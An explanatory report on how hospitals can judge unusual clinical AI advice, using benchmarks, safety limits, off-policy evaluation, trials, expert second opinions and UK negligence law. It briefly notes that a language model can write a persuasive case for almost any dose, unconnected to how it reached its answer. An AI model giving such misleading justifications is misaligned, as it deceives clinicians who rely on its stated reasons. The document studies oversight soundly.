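If four-fifths of physicians would call an error severe, NOHARM's rule will count it as severe only about half the time. The published rates therefore leave out many errors that most physicians would consider severe. But the rule also prevents a single overly cautious rater from deciding the result. A hospital can use two thresholds, letting software block a dose only if every rater called it dangerous and asking a second doctor to review it if any rater did.

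### Scores for newer models

AMBOSS's medical tool LiSA had the lowest rate of severe harm in the 2026 results, 2.9%, and scored 86.15%, according to AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026). In late November 2026, Medscape, a medical information company, announced a score of 88.6% for its Clarus model. An overseer should also ask for the rate of severe harm, because a model's score can improve when it makes far fewer moderate errors, even if its rate of severe harm stays the same.

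*Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026) reports that the general-purpose models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored below Doximity's own tool on NOHARM. Newer versions have since replaced both models, so their results are out of date.

A narrower safety test covers more recent models. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* uses 900 synthetic patients and tests only whether the AI flags those who need prompt attention and does not flag the others. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 73.5 points, but its lead is too small to separate it from the next four models. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.8. Llama 3.1 8B, an old and small model, scored −116.6, which is lower than the score for flagging every patient.

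The company first had to fix its definition of danger, because its earlier labels differed from the reference on 37 of 142 decided cases, about a quarter. It wrote new rules and had reviewers check them blind on 250 fresh cases, but the rules failed three criteria. Most of the failures came from one group of cases, so the company set that group aside and tested the rules on another 250. This time they passed five of six criteria, and the company demoted the rule that failed. Checking the limits on new cases was sensible, but the test no longer covers the group that the company set aside.

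### Limits for the AI Clinician

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) set safety limits for the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor for sepsis. They used expert opinion and published evidence to define four hazards, covering too little and too much of each treatment. They then counted how often doctors' decisions, recorded in a database of intensive care patients, met each definition.

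Mean arterial pressure is the average blood pressure in the arteries. Central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, is a crude guide to how full the circulation is. Both are measured in millimetres of mercury.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Dangerous action | Doctors' decisions that met the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
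| Too much vasopressor | Arterial pressure above 95 | The highest dose range | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Too little fluid | Arterial pressure at most 55, venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.9%) |
| Too much fluid | Arterial pressure at least 75, venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres already accumulated | More than 240 ml an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

The AI Clinician chose the dangerous action less often than doctors did for three of the hazards. For giving too little fluid, the difference was not statistically significant. This fits the AI's tendency to choose less fluid, which helps it avoid giving too much but not too little.

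Festor and colleagues then retrained the AI. Its original training added points when a patient survived and subtracted points when a patient died. They now also subtracted 30 points, a number they found by trial and error, for every decision that met one of the four definitions of a hazardous decision. Over all 984,269 decision points, doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions, while the original AI recommended 20,079 and the retrained AI 18,929. The retrained AI's total was 12% lower than the doctors' but only 6% lower than the original AI's.

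That is a small improvement for actions that the paper calls "obviously" dangerous, because the AI will still choose a penalized action if the expected gain seems large enough. The hospital could instead have its software refuse any vasopressor dose above the limit. It can't handle untreated low blood pressure the same way, because something has to replace the AI's advice and doctors disagree about what, so in that case the software could only call a doctor.

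An overseer can also tell a language model what the limits are. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment led by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York, in which brief safety reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models. Most of these choices remained, so an overseer who uses reminders still needs to check what the model recommends.

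### When doctors break the limit half the time

By the table's definition, doctors left very low blood pressure untreated in more than half of the decisions where it arose. Either intensive care doctors often do something dangerous, or the definition also covers a lot of reasonable care.

There are good reasons to doubt the definition. No agreed threshold separates low pressure from dangerously low pressure. Untreated patients tended to be less ill, with fewer failing organs and less lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Doctors may have decided that these patients could tolerate the low pressure. The researchers tried to exclude dying patients for whom doctors had stopped active treatment, but acknowledge that some probably remained. Withholding the drugs could have been right for those patients.

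But prolonged low pressure can destroy organs, and Festor and colleagues suggest that time pressure and lack of resources may explain some of the untreated cases. They did not compare outcomes for treated and untreated patients, so the study can't show how many were harmed. Most likely, the limit is too crude to block an action automatically but is a good reason for someone to look at the patient.

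The same problem affects the comparison with the AI, because breaking fewer limits is better only if the limits are right for the patients. A doctor who knew that a patient was dying might have broken the limit for a good reason, while an AI without that information could have stayed within it by recommending treatment the patient did not want.

The hospital could ask outside doctors to check the full records of 100 of its own untreated cases for a good reason not to treat. If most records contain one, the limit needs exceptions, such as for patients receiving only comfort care. If few do, the hospital has found a problem with its own practice and should not relax the limit to accommodate it.

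Where doctors exceeded the limit on fluid, their practice seems more likely to be at fault than the limit. Their patients had normal or high blood pressure and had already accumulated more than 10 litres of fluid. These patients also tended to be producing little urine. Doctors commonly give such patients more fluid, but Festor and colleagues warn that this may do harm without helping the kidneys. An AI that withheld the fluid would have disagreed with the doctors in more than a third of these decisions, and it would probably have been right in many of them.

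## Using outcomes to judge unusual advice

The safety limits let the hospital reject fifteen litres of fluid, but they don't help it choose between one litre and three. Patient outcomes could settle that question. If similar patients survive more often on one litre, one litre is better for them, even if most specialists would have given three.

To judge unusual advice by its outcome, someone must be able to observe the result, see it soon enough for it to be useful, and tell whether the decision caused it. In sepsis, hospitals can easily count deaths within 90 days, but some patients die whatever the dose, so a single death is almost no evidence about the doctor's choice. In law, a client who settles never learns what the jury would have awarded. A research programme may take a decade to succeed or fail, and for some questions, waiting for a bad result would be too dangerous.

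Studying many patients makes it easier to tell whether a treatment affected their outcomes. If 25% of patients die on three litres of fluid and 20% on one, a study needs about 1,100 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the groups must also be alike, and in ordinary records they are not. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who are more likely to die anyway, so a simple comparison could make a helpful treatment look harmful.

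### Practice variation as an experiment

Suppose patients who arrive at night see whichever doctor is on duty, and one doctor usually gives a litre of fluid while another usually gives three. For many patients, the amount of fluid then depends on the rota, which is unrelated to how ill they are. Researchers call this *quasi-random assignment* because similar cases reach different experts more or less by chance, although nobody formally randomised them. The disagreement that made concordance hard to interpret is useful here because it lets researchers compare outcomes under different doses.

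The comparison can still mislead. The hospital may call in its most experienced doctor for the worst cases, although it can check for this by comparing the ages and test results of each doctor's patients. Other differences between the doctors are harder to rule out. If those who give less fluid also start antibiotics sooner, their patients may live longer because of the antibiotics. With only ten doctors, such differences could easily decide the result, and adding more patients per doctor would not remove them. The hospital would do better to pool its records with those of many other hospitals.

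### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

American judges decide whether to jail or release defendants before trial. Whether a defendant would come back to court can be observed only if the judge releases him. If the judge jails him and an AI would have released him, there is no outcome to test the AI's unusual recommendation against.

The overseer can't estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files. For example, judges may release young men mainly when their parents come to court, a detail the files don't include. The young men in jail would then be riskier than those who were released, and an AI that judged them by their files would underestimate their risk.

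Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got round part of this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. An example with invented numbers shows how. Lenient and strict judges each see 1,000 similar defendants:

| Who decides | Released | Failed to return to court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 900 | 180 |
| Strict judges | 800 | 150 |
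| Lenient judges, after the AI jails the 100 it considers riskiest | 800 | 120 |

The lenient judges released all 100 people the AI would jail, so those people's outcomes are known, and 60 of them failed to return to court. The AI's rule releases as many people as the strict judges do, but 30 fewer of them fail to return. This comparison requires defendants to be assigned to judges at random, but it works even if the judges disagree about who is risky.

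However, this method can test an AI that jails people whom lenient judges release, but not one that releases people whom even lenient judges jail. The second kind of decision is the one most judges would find alarming.

Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a policy in which the algorithm ranked every defendant by risk. Crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges, because the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. "Crime" here mainly means failing to return to court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. Judges may also have had other aims, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups fairly. The researchers found that the algorithm could reduce violent crime and racial disparities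 too, which makes it harder to defend the judges' choices by saying they had different priorities.

### Testing for heart attacks

Emergency doctors decide which patients to test for a heart attack, and here too the untested patients have no test result. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk and looked at cases where doctors' testing decisions did not match the predicted risk. A doctor who leaves a high-risk patient untested may be making a mistake, or may have noticed something missing from the algorithm's data.

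The outcomes suggested that doctors were both overtesting and undertesting. They tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who gained nothing from the test. They also left predictably high-risk patients untested, some of whom went on to have heart attacks or die. Since a doctor might have had a good reason not to test a very frail patient, the researchers also compared shifts on which doctors tested more with shifts on which they tested less. Patients rarely choose a shift based on how much its doctors test. This natural experiment supported the same conclusion, provided that patients on the shifts with more testing did not also receive better care in other ways.

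An AI that corrected both mistakes might recommend about as many tests as the doctors order, but for different people. An overseer who compared only the totals would miss this change. Comparing individual decisions would show a lot of disagreement, but the overseer would need the outcomes to find out that much of it was an improvement.

### Skill and caution among radiologists

Two radiologists may disagree about a chest X-ray because one is more cautious or because one is better at reading it. Outcomes can help separate these explanations. If radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in caution, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss fewer cases. But David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu found, in records from the American health service for veterans, that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it. Differences in caution alone can't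 explain that pattern, so some radiologists must have been less accurate than others.

The study covered more than 4 million potential pneumonia cases. Differences in radiologists' skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. Missing pneumonia is usually worse than a false alarm, so a radiologist who knows she can't identify it very well has good reason to diagnose it more often. If a hospital ordered her to diagnose it less often to match her colleagues, she could miss even more cases.

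The researchers had to assume that X-rays reached radiologists more or less at random, and that a missed pneumonia would usually be diagnosed soon afterwards. Some infections clear up unnoticed, so the researchers also needed a statistical model to estimate the true number of cases.

Their result is a reason for caution at the sepsis hospital. Suppose patients do worse under doctors who give three litres. Three litres may be too much, or those doctors may be worse at recognising which patients need it. If the problem is recognising who needs it, an AI that gave everyone less fluid would not fix it.

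### Estimating results from old records

The AI Clinician is harder to test this way because it chooses new doses every four hours, and no doctor's habits match its choices throughout a patient's stay. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built it from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one American hospital (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). They grouped patients' measurements into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The program then calculated which combination seemed to give the best chance of survival in each state, scoring each survival as 100 points and each death as −100.

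The AI's policy scored 84.5 and the doctors' scored 56.9 on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. No patient had received treatment on the AI's advice. The AI's score came from *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates a new policy's results from records of decisions people made under an old one.

Suppose 20 of 100 similar patients received one litre and 80 received three, and the AI would have given one litre to all of them. The 80 give no direct evidence about the AI's choice, so the other 20 have to stand in for everyone, and each counts five times. This is *importance sampling*. The general rule for one decision is:

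weight = chance that the AI would choose the dose given ÷ chance that doctors would choose it

For a series of decisions, researchers multiply the weights from every step. If the AI always recommends a single dose, the top of the fraction is 1 when the doctor gave that dose and 0 when she did not. One mismatch therefore makes the whole product zero and removes the patient from the calculation. Over 13 four-hour steps, about the average stay in one set of sepsis records, hardly anyone may be left:

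| Chance that a doctor gives the AI's dose at each step | Patients who match at all 13 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 4 |
| 70% | 1 in 100 |
| 50% | 1 in 8,200 |
| 30% | 1 in 6.3 million |

(The table assumes that the steps are independent.) Off-policy evaluation is therefore weakest for unusual advice. If an AI recommends doses that few doctors give, its score depends on a handful of patients, and one more death among them can change it drastically.

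*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) shows how severe this problem can be. In its test of a sepsis policy similar to the AI Clinician's, only 25 of the 3,855 patients on average had any weight. Those patients were also atypical, having stayed in intensive care for less than a third of the usual time. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients had any weight. Three of the five researchers behind the AI Clinician also worked on this paper, which came out several months before the system did.

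Under one standard method, the policy that scored best was never to give anyone fluid or vasopressors. The only patients whose treatment matched this policy had received neither, and most of them were less ill to begin with. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) abandons off-policy evaluation for sepsis for much the same reason. The denominator of the fraction, the probability that a doctor would choose each dose, is also uncertain because no record states it. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) uses four statistical models to estimate it.

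Small samples can also mislead the AI while it is learning. Suppose 70% of patients survive on the usual dose and 60% would survive on a rare dose that only four patients have received. There is a 13% chance that all four survived, in which case the rare dose would look perfect. With ten such doses, the chance that at least one looks perfect is about 75%. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a similar criticism from 2019, that a program may recommend dangerous treatment for the sickest patients because the usual treatments have poor results and rare ones have high but unreliable estimates.

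### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to reproduce the system and found that giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They argued that the original system's score could have the same flaw. They also illustrated what their version of the AI would have done for one patient whose blood pressure had stayed very low for hours.

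Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the critics had built a different model, from only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and that one patient's case proves nothing. Both points are fair. They added that a system biased towards healthy, untreated patients would recommend no treatment, whereas theirs recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This shows that the AI had not simply learned to do nothing, but not that the patients whose treatment happened to match its advice were typical.

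The reply also stresses that the AI could choose only doses that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended combination. In the other 237, 5% or fewer had. Even 5% is very little when a patient's treatment has to match the AI's advice at every step. Komorowski and colleagues accept that "little inference can be drawn" about who was right when the AI and the doctors differ, and those are the cases an overseer most needs to know about.

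The original score is also hard to believe. With 100 points for survival and −100 for death, a score of 84.5 would mean that about 8% of patients died, compared with 16.4% in the test hospitals. Better dosing of two common treatments would have had to halve deaths from sepsis. According to the 2018 paper, all attempts at a new treatment over more than a decade had failed.

As further evidence, Komorowski and colleagues reported that death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors had given roughly the doses the AI recommended. Yet Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for policies of giving random doses or none at all. The sickest patients receive very large doses, which are far from what almost any policy would recommend, and they often die.

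None of this shows that the AI's advice was bad. The 2019 reply calls the system "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and its makers had always said it needed testing on real patients. Gottesman and colleagues say of doses that doctors never give that "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried." They recommend using old records for more modest purposes, such as finding which of the doctors' existing choices worked best.

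Researchers can add experts' guesses about what would have happened on another dose. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) tested this on simulated sepsis patients. With ideal guesses, the equivalent of 994 out of 1,000 patients counted towards the estimate. But real doctors would have to supply the guesses, and the hospital turned to outcomes because its doctors disagreed about what the doses would do.

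### Randomised trials and equipoise

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems by assigning treatments at random. The groups are then alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, and the trial can include doses that doctors rarely give.

Doctors may not knowingly give half their patients a worse treatment, so a trial needs an ethical justification. The usual one is *clinical equipoise*, which the philosopher Benjamin Freedman described in 1987 as honest disagreement in the expert community about which treatment is better. An individual doctor can be sure that three litres is right and still take part, because she knows that competent colleagues are equally sure of one litre. The hospital's study found its own doctors evenly split, which is good evidence of equipoise.

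A trial is harder to justify when almost no specialist would give the dose being tested. The hospital could support one with off-policy estimates, results from quasi-random assignment and a panel's judgment that the dose is not dangerous. It could also start with a small change, such as half a litre less fluid than usual, and go further only if patients do well.

Equipoise makes a trial look unethical when nearly every expert believes in the treatment, even if their belief rests on weak evidence. Doctors long regarded opening a narrowed heart artery as the obvious treatment for stable angina, chest pain that comes on predictably with effort. They usually put in a stent, a small tube that holds the artery open. The COURAGE trial, published in 2007, randomly assigned 2,287 patients to drugs alone or drugs plus this procedure. Over about four and a half years, 19.0% of those who had the procedure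 died or had a heart attack, compared with 18.5% of those on drugs alone. In the larger ISCHEMIA trial of 2020, in which some patients had bypass surgery instead, 145 patients died with early procedures and 144 without.

Stents relieve chest pain, so some patients may still reasonably want one. But an AI that advised against this common practice could have been right, as could one that advised against keyhole surgery for knee osteoarthritis.

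Such reversals are not rare. Roughly 13% of the articles that tested a medical practice in one year of the *New England Journal of Medicine* overturned it, according to Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic*. This does not mean that 13% of all medical practice is wrong, because researchers tend to test practices they have doubts about. *Behind the Magic* adds that an AI that searches the literature may be slow to reflect a reversal. For years after COURAGE, papers in favour of stents still outnumbered those against, and a search that ranks papers by how closely they match the question ignores the quality of their evidence.

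### Trials of AI advice in Kenya

Some of the best evidence on whether AI advice helps real patients comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do, and a tool called AI Consult checks the notes they type for mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits the tool with stopping her from sending him home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Stories like this show that the tool can help, but not how often it helps or whether it sometimes does harm.

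A study by OpenAI and Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found that clinical officers with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Physicians decided what counted as an error by reading the records, so these figures still depend on expert opinion.

A randomised trial then measured patient outcomes. Researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved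 clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that officers with the tool made better decisions and kept better notes, although patients' short-term outcomes did not measurably change.

Better decisions may have failed to improve outcomes because there was little room for improvement. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without AI, and many minor illnesses get better whatever the clinician does. To detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need roughly 10,800 patients in each group, and more because each officer treats many of them. Two weeks is also too short to show some of the most important benefits. If an officer sends home a child with a heart defect, the case may not count as a treatment failure by day 14.

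The officers may not have used the advice well, either. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a separate analysis of almost 1,500 visits to Kenyan clinics. The AI's recommendations matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for changing their notes. When they did act on its suggestions, they were more likely to adopt harmful ones than beneficial ones. A trial measures the combined effect of the AI and the people using it, so a disappointing result does not prove the advice was poor.

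### What trials miss

A trial with thousands of patients can miss a rare disaster. If an AI's advice killed one patient in 10,000, a trial the size of the one in Kenya would have a 63% chance of recording no such deaths. A health service that used the AI for a million patients would have about 100 such deaths. So hospitals still need safety limits and have to keep looking for harm after a successful trial.

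Trials of AI advice also tend to provide little evidence about its unusual recommendations, because most advice is ordinary. Suppose the sepsis AI's advice differs from the doctor's choice for one patient in ten, and following it in those cases would cut the death rate from 25% to 20%. Across all patients, the death rate would fall by only half a percentage point, and a trial that randomised everyone would need about 234,000 patients to detect that. If the hospital randomised only the patients for whom the two choices differed, it would need about 2,200 of them and would have to screen about 22,000 patients to find them. The doctor would have to write down her choice before seeing the AI's, and the trial would have to exclude any dose that broke a safety limit.

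AI models also change faster than researchers can test them. PATH, the health organisation that launched the Kenyan trial, expected results by the end of 2025, but they appeared in June 2026. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024 and replaced several times by then. A newer model might give better advice, or it might have new faults.

A hospital can check each update without repeating the whole trial by running the new version on patient data from the old trial and comparing the doses the two versions recommend. Where the doses match, the trial's results still apply, as long as doctors respond to the new version's advice in the same way. If most of the changed doses are for the sickest patients, the hospital should keep using the old version for them until it has tested the new one.

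## Deciding about a single unusual recommendation

Trials and old records show how the AI does over many patients, but the doctor has to decide about one. His blood pressure is falling, and the AI recommends only 250 ml of fluid over the next four hours, with a high dose of vasopressor. None of the ten doctors in the hospital's study would have given a patient like him less than a litre. The doctor treating him has perhaps ten minutes to decide.

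A sensible procedure starts with quick checks that can settle the matter by themselves, and leaves the phone calls and the arithmetic until later. Each step can miss something. (Whether busy reviewers carry out such steps properly is a separate question.)

### Five checks before the decision

The doctor starts with the safety limits, which the hospital set at doses that nearly all its experts call dangerous. If the advice breaks one, she rejects it, unless she and a second doctor can name a reason the limit doesn't fit this patient. Advice within the limits can still be dangerous, because they cover only the dangers somebody thought of, and usually one drug at a time. For example, a vasopressor dose that most patients tolerate could deprive the gut of blood in a man whose arteries are already narrow.

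She then compares each part of the advice with what her colleagues do. If three of the ten doctors would have given as much vasopressor, only the fluid needs explaining. The result depends on which doctors the hospital asked, since another hospital's staff might give 250 ml routinely. The comparison also misses harmful advice that most doctors would give. She can't investigate every ordinary recommendation, so the hospital has to look for those mistakes in its outcome data.

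The third check is for facts that the AI lacks or has misread. The record may give the patient's weight as 70 kg when he weighs 110, or leave out the kidney disease his wife mentioned. The AI may also have used something the doctor overlooked. If an ambulance crew gave him two litres of fluid on the way, another 250 ml is quite ordinary. She should correct the record, run the AI again and see whether the dose changes. This check can't find a fact that nobody has collected, so if nobody knows how well his heart pumps, a quick ultrasound scan may be more useful than further argument.

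Fourth, she asks for the AI's reasons and sources. If it cites a trial, she can check whether the trial exists, enrolled patients like hers, and found what the AI claims. One invented or misread source is a good reason to doubt the rest. Accurate sources are weaker evidence in the AI's favour, because a language model can write a persuasive case for almost any dose, and that case may have little to do with how it produced the number.

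Finally, she phones two specialists, one who usually gives a litre and one who usually gives three. She describes the patient and asks each for a dose before mentioning the AI. Few specialists would pick an unusual dose themselves, so she also reads out several possible treatments, including the AI's, and asks which are dangerous.

The two should come from different schools because a second opinion is worth little if it merely repeats the first. Suppose 10% of the AI's unusual recommendations are unsafe. Suppose also that a specialist calls 70% of the unsafe ones dangerous, but makes the same complaint about 20% of the sound ones. The chance that the advice is unsafe then becomes:

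| What the specialists say | They judge independently | The second always repeats the first |
|---|---|---|
| Both call it dangerous | 58% | 28% |
| Only one calls it dangerous | 13% | Cannot happen |
| Neither calls it dangerous | 1.5% | 4% |

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proves the general rule. The weight that a second opinion adds is:

chance that the second expert agrees with the first when the first is right ÷ chance that the second agrees when the first is wrong

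If the two chances are equal, the fraction is 1 and the second opinion adds nothing, however reliable the second expert is. For example, a guru's followers agree with him whether he is right or wrong. The same is true of someone who copies the first expert only 40% of the time, as long as he copies errors as often as truths. A specialist who has already seen the AI's dose may adjust her own towards it, which would make her agreement weaker evidence that the dose is right.

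Even well-chosen specialists can share a mistake, and at three in the morning the doctor may reach only one of them.

### Weighing the possible harm

The doctor can now compare what she stands to gain and lose. Let usual treatment score 0. If the AI's advice is sound, following it gains 5 points. If it is unsafe, following it loses 50. With a 10% chance that it is unsafe:

expected value = (0.9 × 5) − (0.1 × 50) = −0.5

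The advice is probably right, and she should still not follow it in full. But she could start in stages. She gives the 250 ml, raises the vasopressor step by step, checks his blood pressure and urine every half hour, and keeps a litre of fluid ready. If this cuts the possible loss to 10 and the possible gain to 4:

expected value = (0.9 × 4) − (0.1 × 10) = +2.6

The best choice depends on how likely the advice is to be unsafe:

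| Chance that the advice is unsafe | Follow in full | Start in stages | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +4.45 | +3.86 | Follow in full |
| 5% | +2.25 | +3.30 | Start in stages |
| 10% | −0.50 | +2.60 | Start in stages |
| 20% | −6.00 | +1.20 | Start in stages |
| 30% | −11.50 | −0.20 | Reject |

With these values, she should follow the advice in full if the chance is below about 2.4%, reject it if the chance is above about 29%, and start in stages in between. She therefore doesn't need a precise estimate. If she can only place the chance between 5% and 25%, she should still start in stages. But the specialists' opinions can change the choice. If they judge independently, the chance rises to 58% if both object, so she should reject the advice, and falls to 1.5% if neither does, so she can follow it in full.

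Staging works only if harm appears early and she can reverse it. If going short of fluid for an hour could do lasting damage, the staged loss might be 40 instead of 10, and the expected value at 10% would fall to −0.4. Other actions, such as an amputation, have no trial stage. The numbers also depend on judgments about what matters. A patient who dreads disability more than death would put different values on the same outcomes. Rejecting the advice scores 0 only because outcomes are measured against usual treatment, which may also do harm.

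Sometimes the unusual advice is the cautious choice. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old whose doctor suspects a stomach or bowel complaint and plans to send him home, while an AI flags a probable heart problem and advises admission. Suppose admitting him brings 50 units of benefit if the AI is right and 2 units of harm if it is wrong. The doctor should then admit him whenever the AI has more than about a 4% chance of being right, even if she still believes it is wrong. Pozzi and Jongsma argue that doctors need not resolve every such disagreement, and ask how to tell which ones they must resolve.

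The remaining option is to refer the decision to a senior colleague. This makes sense when the plausible estimates fall on both sides of one of the thresholds and the patient can wait. But the colleague may know no more than she does, and sepsis gets worse quickly, so she needs a default treatment in the meantime.

Referral can also help uncover recurring faults in the AI. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into layers. One person corrects single outputs in real time, another looks for faults across many cases and can have the system retrained, and a third enforces the rules. If the AI recommends too little fluid whenever the patient's weight is missing, no single doctor is likely to notice, but someone who collects all the flagged cases could. Gaube and colleagues also warn that an organisation can make people responsible for preventing harm without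 giving them the power to do it. The procedure is useless if the doctor's only real choice is to click "accept".

### Judging the adviser

The 10% is the weakest number in the calculation. Goldman discusses a similar problem, how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including qualifications), their interests and biases, and their track records. The sepsis doctor isn't a layperson, but her training doesn't settle a question that divides her profession, and the patient's family has even less basis for judging. Goldman was writing about human experts, and some of these kinds of evidence carry over to an AI adviser better than others.

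*Arguments* lose most of their value as evidence of expertise when they come from a language model. Goldman thought a listener could learn something even from a debate too technical to follow, because an expert who rebuts every objection probably knows more than one who can't. He thought quick, smooth answers might also be a sign of expertise, though he warned that well-coached witnesses can give them. A language model answers quickly and smoothly whether it is right or wrong, and it can produce a rebuttal to any objection, even when the objection is correct. The listener can still check particular claims, as the doctor did with the AI's sources.

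Agreement counts only to the extent that the opinions are independent. Ten runs of the same model are close to one opinion, and so are ten doctors who have all asked that model. Agreement among models from different companies is worth something, but less than agreement among the same number of independent opinions, because the models learn from much of the same text.

*Qualifications* mean less for an AI than for a person. Someone who passes a medical exam can usually do many things the exam didn't test, such as noticing that a patient has turned blue. An AI that passes the same exam may lack those abilities. Goldman adds that credentials ultimately rest on agreement with the people who award them. They are therefore weak evidence on a question where those people disagree.

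The *interests* of the people behind an AI system remain useful evidence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An overseer should likewise ask who paid for an AI's tests and whether the hospital bought it to save money. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect, and an AI that learned from the field's literature will probably have it too.

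*Track records* remain the most useful evidence, and Goldman thought they might be the best evidence about human experts as well. Only an expert can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see on the day whether the prediction was right. An AI's record can be much longer than any doctor's, because the hospital can run the AI on thousands of old cases. But the record must cover unusual recommendations, which are few, and somebody must be able to tell how they turned out. If the hospital has followed up 30 of them and found none unsafe, the true rate of unsafe recommendations could still be almost 10%. To show that the rate is below the 2.4% threshold, the hospital would need to find none unsafe in about 120.

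*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that laypeople will dependably reach better-justified beliefs by judging how reliable the experts are. This objection is fair when a patient's relative can only compare confident-sounding advice from an AI and a doctor, but it is weaker when a hospital keeps a log of the AI's unusual advice and what happened next.

### How courts treat unusual practice

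Courts have long had to separate negligent doctors from merely unusual ones. In Britain the basic rule comes from the 1957 case *Bolam*, and the UK Supreme Court restated it in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Under this rule, a doctor is not negligent in diagnosis or treatment if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. That body need not be a majority, so a doctor may practise in a way that most of her colleagues would not.

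A later case, *Bolitho*, added that in rare cases a judge may reject the supporting experts' opinion because it cannot withstand logical analysis. Distinguished witnesses are not enough to save the doctor if the judge finds that their view is not "reasonable or responsible", in the words that isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* quotes. Under *Bolam*, the court asks how unusual the practice is, by checking whether respectable doctors do the same thing, while *Bolitho* lets it consider whether the practice makes sense, which is closer to asking whether it is unsafe.

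Both rules concern what doctors do, while the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerns what they tell their patients. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would be too wide to pass through her pelvis. Her doctor did not routinely warn diabetic women of this risk, because she thought grave injury to the baby was very unlikely and expected women who knew of the risk to choose a caesarean, which she did not think was in their interest. The baby was born with serious disabilities. The Scottish courts applied *Bolam* and found for the health board, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them.

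The court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to ensure that the patient knows the reasonable alternatives and every material risk. A risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person in the patient's situation, or if the doctor should realise that it would matter to this particular patient. The court refused to reduce materiality to percentages, so a doctor can't leave out a danger of the AI's advice because its probability falls below some threshold. The court also observed that doctors who give patients different amounts of information may differ only in how much they respect patients, which is no reason for the law to defer to them.

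In *McCulloch*, the UK Supreme Court then settled which alternatives count as reasonable. Neil McCulloch, aged 39, died the day after leaving hospital with an inflamed heart lining. His cardiologist had not offered him anti-inflammatory drugs because he said he had no pain when she saw him and the diagnosis was unclear. Some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, but others supported her decision. The court applied the *Bolam* test and found no negligence. It gave the example of a doctor who considers four of ten possible treatments reasonable, a view that responsible colleagues support. She must discuss those four, and the option of no treatment if that is also reasonable, but she need not discuss the other six.

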